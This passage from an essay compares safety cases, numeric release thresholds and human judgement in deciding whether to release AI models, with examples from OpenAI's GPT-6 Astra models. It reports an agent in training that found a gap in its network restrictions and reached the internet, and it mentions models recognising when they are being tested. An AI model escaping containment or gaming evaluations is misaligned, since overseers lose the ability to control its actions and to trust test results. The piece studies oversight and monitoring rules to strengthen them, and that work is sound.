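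On 20 September, in the week before the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint notes that this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety case for that training run would presumably have claimed that the agent couldn't reach the internet. That claim would have been plausible but false, and an orderly document would have made it look more secure than it was. Before a training run, there is no finished model to test, so a safety case has to depend heavily on such claims about containment and on what earlier models did.

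The most serious weakness of safety cases is that the developer chooses which dangers to consider. An argument can cover all of those dangers and still omit the gap that the model later exploits. The remedy is to give people outside the team the time and access to try to refute each claim before anyone relies on it, and the authority to delay the training run if they succeed.

### Limits fixed in advance

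With a safety case, someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough. The best reason to replace that decision with a numerical limit is that the developer can set the limit before it knows the result, when it hasn't announced a launch and has nothing to lose by failing the model. A month before release, the people who decide know how much a delay would cost and which competitor would benefit. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standards, but without a published limit to check against, nobody outside the company can rule that out.

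Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that the model came close, but without a published bar, readers can't tell how close it came or whether the next model met the same bar.

A numerical commitment needs rules for judging the test results as well as a threshold. Suppose OpenAI had promised to release a model only if it exceeds its authorised scope in fewer than 5% of tasks, and tested it on 400 tasks. Without a further rule, a model with 19 violations (4.75%) would pass, although its true rate could easily be 6%. If OpenAI had instead promised 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the model could have at most 12 violations. This would protect users better, but a model with a true rate of 3% would fail more than 40% of the time. The developer would then be tempted to test it again, so the commitment must also set the number of attempts allowed.

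A company can also withdraw a commitment it has put in writing. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Publishing the pledge was still useful, because outsiders could see when Anthropic withdrew it and ask why, which they couldn't have done if the pledge had been private.

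### The case for judgement

People who set limits in advance can only set them for the failures they expect. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 0% on two of the tests in the table above. If OpenAI had used those tests to fix limits in early September, a new model could have matched that rate while becoming less honest in ways the tests don't cover. People who read transcripts can notice a new fault and act on it the same day. A fixed rule based on last year's problems might have allowed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had improved in other respects, but OpenAI used its judgement and stopped it.

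Developers also revise their tests. On 22 September, six days before the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI noted in the GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it published the model's results on the new versions. A 5% limit set for the old version of a test has no clear meaning on the new one. Keeping the old test would preserve the limit, but models are increasingly able to recognise tests, so the results of a test that can't be revised will eventually mean little, even if they are easy to check against the limit.

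This is a strong argument for letting people stop a model that has passed every test, but a much weaker one for letting them release a model that has failed. The policy that suits an agent's stated confidence would suit releases as well. Results beyond a published limit would block the release, and judgement could add reasons to hold a model back but couldn't cancel a failure. If the developer thought a limit was a mistake, it could change the limit publicly, explain why, and apply the new one to the next model. This policy would sometimes delay a good model because of a bad test, but a few weeks' delay is reasonable for a model at the Critical level.

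Some decisions require only a rule for what happens when people are unsure, rather than a score. OpenAI has such a rule for training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People still make the judgement, but the default is set in advance, and anyone with the logs can later check whether staff followed the rule. In the 20 September incident, the alert came after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule was in force and covered that alert, staff either missed the deadline or had grounds to think the alarm was false, and an outside reviewer could find out which.
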